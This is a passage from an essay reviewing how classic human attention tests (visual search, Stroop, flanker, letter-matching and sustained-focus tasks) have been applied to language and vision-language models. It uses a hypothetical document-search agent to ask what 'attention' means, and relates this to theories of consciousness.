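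Adding a third kind of distractor, blue circles, made the search easier for people and harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues think people ignored everything blue. In a display of 128 objects, that would leave 65 yellow objects to check in the original search, but only 43 when blue circles replaced some of the other objects. The models, which had to answer without any intermediate reasoning, seem not to have used this strategy.

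For models that reason before answering, Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used another measure, counting the tokens they wrote while reasoning as a rough substitute for reaction time. In one task, the models looked for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table shows how much effort each extra item added. The human results come from an earlier study, which used coloured bars instead of letters.

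| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 milliseconds | 25.7 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |

GPT-5.5 and people both used more effort as the display grew. People's effort rose faster when there was no target, because they had to check more of the display before ruling one out. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, but this doesn't seem to be a fixed feature of the model. When it looked for a black T among black Ls, it followed the human pattern, with each extra letter adding 12.5 tokens if the T was absent and 3.8 if it was present.

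Claude Opus 4.8 found the black T just as reliably but wrote only three or four tokens per trial, however many letters there were. Any search it carried out did not appear in its written reasoning. Token counts can show that a model is working harder, but a low count therefore doesn't rule out a search.

### Conflict between two answers

Stroop and flanker tasks are easier to adapt. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 47 models both tasks and more realistic versions, such as one with a photograph of a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". In the standard versions, average accuracy was 85.2% when the two sources of information agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. The largest models did about equally well in both conditions. But in harder versions with a second conflict, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 29.7%.

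*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 publicly downloadable models with people who had done similar tasks. Its text version of the Stroop test used written colour labels instead of coloured ink.

| | Information agrees | Information conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% correct | 92.5% correct |
| Models | 92.6% correct | 55.5% correct |

When the word and the colour label conflicted, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. The gap between models and people was much smaller in the flanker task, where conflict lowered the models' performance by 12.5 percentage points and people's by 5.9. The study could not rule out that the flanker drop was the same for both. A single answer to whether machines resolve conflict would hide this difference between the tasks.

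The wording of the instructions also matters. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen2-VL to name ink colours. When the word and the ink colour conflicted, it was right on 60.0% of images with a short question, but on only 31.1% with a longer instruction that told it to ignore the written word. Across further wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The model may therefore score low because it misunderstood the task, or because mentioning the word made the word more distracting.

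A model that succeeds on single words can fail on a list. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave models images of lists of colour words in conflicting inks. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% with five words to 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. The researchers found similar results with the newer GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

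Difficulty seeing the colours does not explain the collapse. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that accuracy was nearly perfect when rows of Xs replaced the words. Patel added that models tend to solve the task perfectly by writing and running code, but considers this a way of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision so they can't read the words.

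Running code is a legitimate way to succeed if we want to know whether the whole system can follow an instruction despite misleading information. But it does not show whether the model can suppress its tendency to read, because the code bypasses that ability.

### Does a human-like score show a human-like process?

Similar scores are weak evidence that people and models use similar processes. Zhang and colleagues point out that both might find the same searches difficult because those images would be difficult for any observer. Similarly, two calculators can both take longer with larger numbers even if their circuits differ.

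Researchers learn more by changing something inside the model. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) gave 13 models images with two colour words and asked for both ink colours. People usually handle a conflict better just after handling another one, and so did 12 of the models. The exception already named every colour correctly, so it had little room to improve.

Hu then looked inside one model, InternVL 3.5 4B, and found a group of internal features that was more active when one conflict followed another. Disabling the group raised errors on a conflicting second word from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word had matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it had not. Disabling the group had little effect when the second word matched its ink. This is good evidence that the features help the model handle conflict, but not that it handles conflict as people do. Hu also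 warns that the first conflict may simply have made the instructions clearer.

Hou and colleagues tested whether conflict tasks measure a shared ability in models. They used a model family's scores on some tasks to predict its scores on others. Grouping tasks by the ability they supposedly measure, such as putting Stroop and flanker tasks under cognitive control, did not reliably improve the predictions compared with grouping them at random. Scores across all the tasks tended to rise with model size. A model's Stroop score may therefore reflect its general ability, but there is little sign that it reflects attention in particular.

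### Staying on task and keeping things in mind

Sustained readiness is harder to test, because a language model computes nothing until it has input. Hou and colleagues' flanker task included written versions of the cues psychologists give people, but it left out the timing of those cues and did not measure reaction times. It therefore couldn't show whether a warning prepares a model to respond faster.

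Studies of long tasks measure something closer to persistence. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), models read a series of 24 letters and had to compare each letter with the one two places earlier. From about halfway through, Gemma 2 27B increasingly compared each letter with the one just before it, while Llama 3.1 70B followed the instruction throughout.

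Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models repeat one operation many times, such as replacing letters according to a rule. If each step had the same independent chance of error, p, the chance of completing N steps correctly would be:

chance of success = (1 − p)^N

If errors were independent, a model with a 1% error rate per step would complete 10 steps correctly 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. The researchers found that errors were not independent in any of the models and tasks they studied. Errors built up faster than this calculation predicts, until accuracy fell sharply. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) proposes detecting such decline partly by measuring how much a model's attention weights on its instructions shrink as it writes.

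These failures resemble a tired sentry's lapses, but their cause is different. A sentry can lose concentration during an hour in which nothing happens, whereas a model's state doesn't change while it waits between messages. Its performance declines only as the text gets longer.

The letter task also tests working memory. In the CogBattery version, models wrongly reported a match on 32.8% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7.1% for people. But the earlier letters remained in the text the models could use, so the result doesn't measure how much they can remember. Gong and Zhang suggest in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that self-attention causes models to do worse when they have to look further back.

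Prinz's criterion is hard to apply here because "available" could mean two things. All the earlier letters are available in the sense that the model can draw on them, and on that reading it attends to everything in its text at once. If "available" means that the model can use the right letter when it needs to, many models often fail to attend to that letter.

### An agent with 300 documents

Consider an agent, a language model connected to software that lets it search files and read messages. Its user asks it to find the date a company signed its lease. The agent has 300 documents to search, including a signed lease dated 10 March and several drafts dated 3 March. While it works, other messages arrive. Most are irrelevant, but one asks it to find the monthly rent too.

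**Cue-driven selection.** Suppose the user tells the agent that the lease is probably in the property folder. The agent meets this criterion if correct hints help it find leases sooner and wrong ones delay it. The bar is low, since a simple program that opened the suggested folder first would also pass.

**Conflict resolution.** The agent has to answer "10 March" even though several drafts give "3 March". We could test it by adding more drafts, or a message telling it to use the draft date. It might answer correctly with five misleading drafts and fail with 50, so whether it passes could depend on how strong the conflict is.

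**Sustained readiness.** The model is inactive between messages, and the software starts it when one arrives. The system is therefore ready in roughly the way a doorbell is. But if the user warned the agent to expect an urgent message, it might start checking its inbox after every document. The agent as a whole would then be more sensitive to messages, although the model on its own would still do nothing while it waited.

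**Availability to working memory.** The agent may have the request for the rent in its text and still fail to act on it. If being in the text counts as being available, the agent attended to the request. If the agent must also be able to report and use the request, we would need to check whether it could. This criterion is easier to apply to an agent that keeps short notes and discards the rest, because only some information gets into the notes.

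**Selection for action.** If the agent's answer changes when we change the date in the signed lease to 12 March, but not when we alter the drafts, then the signed lease is guiding the response. For Wu, the remaining question is whether the agent is a subject or only a complicated version of the gumball machine.

A successful agent could therefore meet the first two criteria, and the third only as a whole system, while it remains an open question whether it meets the last two. These verdicts wouldn't contradict one another, because each is about a different ability.

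### What theories of consciousness need

The choice of concept matters because some theories use attention to explain consciousness. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The workspace has limited room, so the relevant kind of attention for this theory is the selection of what enters it.

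A machine could do well on a cueing task without such a gate, by giving a cued item an advantage in one system and never sharing the result with other systems. Self-attention layers aren't enough either, because they can combine information from many tokens without forcing it through a narrow shared channel. The agent that keeps short notes is a more promising candidate, if its notes are available to all its other parts and affect what they do.

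Attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed, holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control that attention and leads people to believe that they have conscious experience. A machine could select information perfectly well without the model of its own attention that this theory requires.

Asking an agent what distracted it is a weak test for such a model, because a language model can write a plausible answer by imitating how people talk about distraction. The evidence would be stronger if the agent's reports changed when researchers secretly altered what was influencing it, and if it used the same information to get back on task.

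Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned several theories into a list of indicators for assessing AI systems. The indicators based on global workspace theory include specialised subsystems and a limited-capacity workspace, as The Decoder's *Researchers identify potential indicators of consciousness in AI systems* explains. Another is selective attention that controls entry to the workspace. The indicator based on attention schema theory is a model that represents the system's attention and helps control it. The list therefore uses more than one concept of attention, and a system could meet one of these two attention indicators without the other.

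Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious, but saw no obvious barrier to building one that is. A later article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, proposes using indicators to adjust how confident we are that a system is conscious. Anyone doing this would need to know which concept of attention an indicator uses. For example, a good Stroop score would be weak evidence of a shared workspace, and sustained readiness would be weak evidence that a system models its own attention.

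### Does splitting the question dodge it?

A critic might accept the answers to all five narrower questions about the agent and object that they still don't settle whether it is paying attention. This objection would be fair if a single theory of attention were correct, because only that theory's criterion would matter. If Wu is right, for example, the agent could fail every test of alertness and still attend.

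But the critic has to say what a further "yes" would add. They might mean that the agent is a subject, or that it has an experience of concentrating. Whether either is true is an important question, but calling it a question about attention doesn't make it easier to answer. Or they might mean that the five abilities have some deeper connection, which researchers can test by checking whether a change that improves one ability also improves the others.

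Another objection is that these criteria come from research on humans and assume that machines must attend as we do. Some human measures do transfer badly. Some require a physical key press, and a model may do poorly on others because it struggles to read small print rather than because it fails to attend. A model also shouldn't be marked down for outperforming humans. In Wick's study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 counted up to four Ts in a crowded display with at least 96.7% accuracy, without the undercounting that human research would predict.

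Researchers can avoid much of this bias by separating the function from the human way of performing it, as they did with honeybees. A machine doesn't have to respond 50 milliseconds faster after a valid cue, but the cue must give something an advantage. A machine that performs the function without making human errors meets the criterion, though we have less reason to expect findings about human attention to hold for it.

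Dropping human details can also make a test too easy. A program that receives the ink colour as a number will always name it correctly, but it hasn't resolved a conflict, because the written word never prompted a competing answer. A perfect Stroop score is therefore evidence of conflict resolution only if the system had some tendency to give the wrong answer, and researchers may have to look inside the machine to find out.
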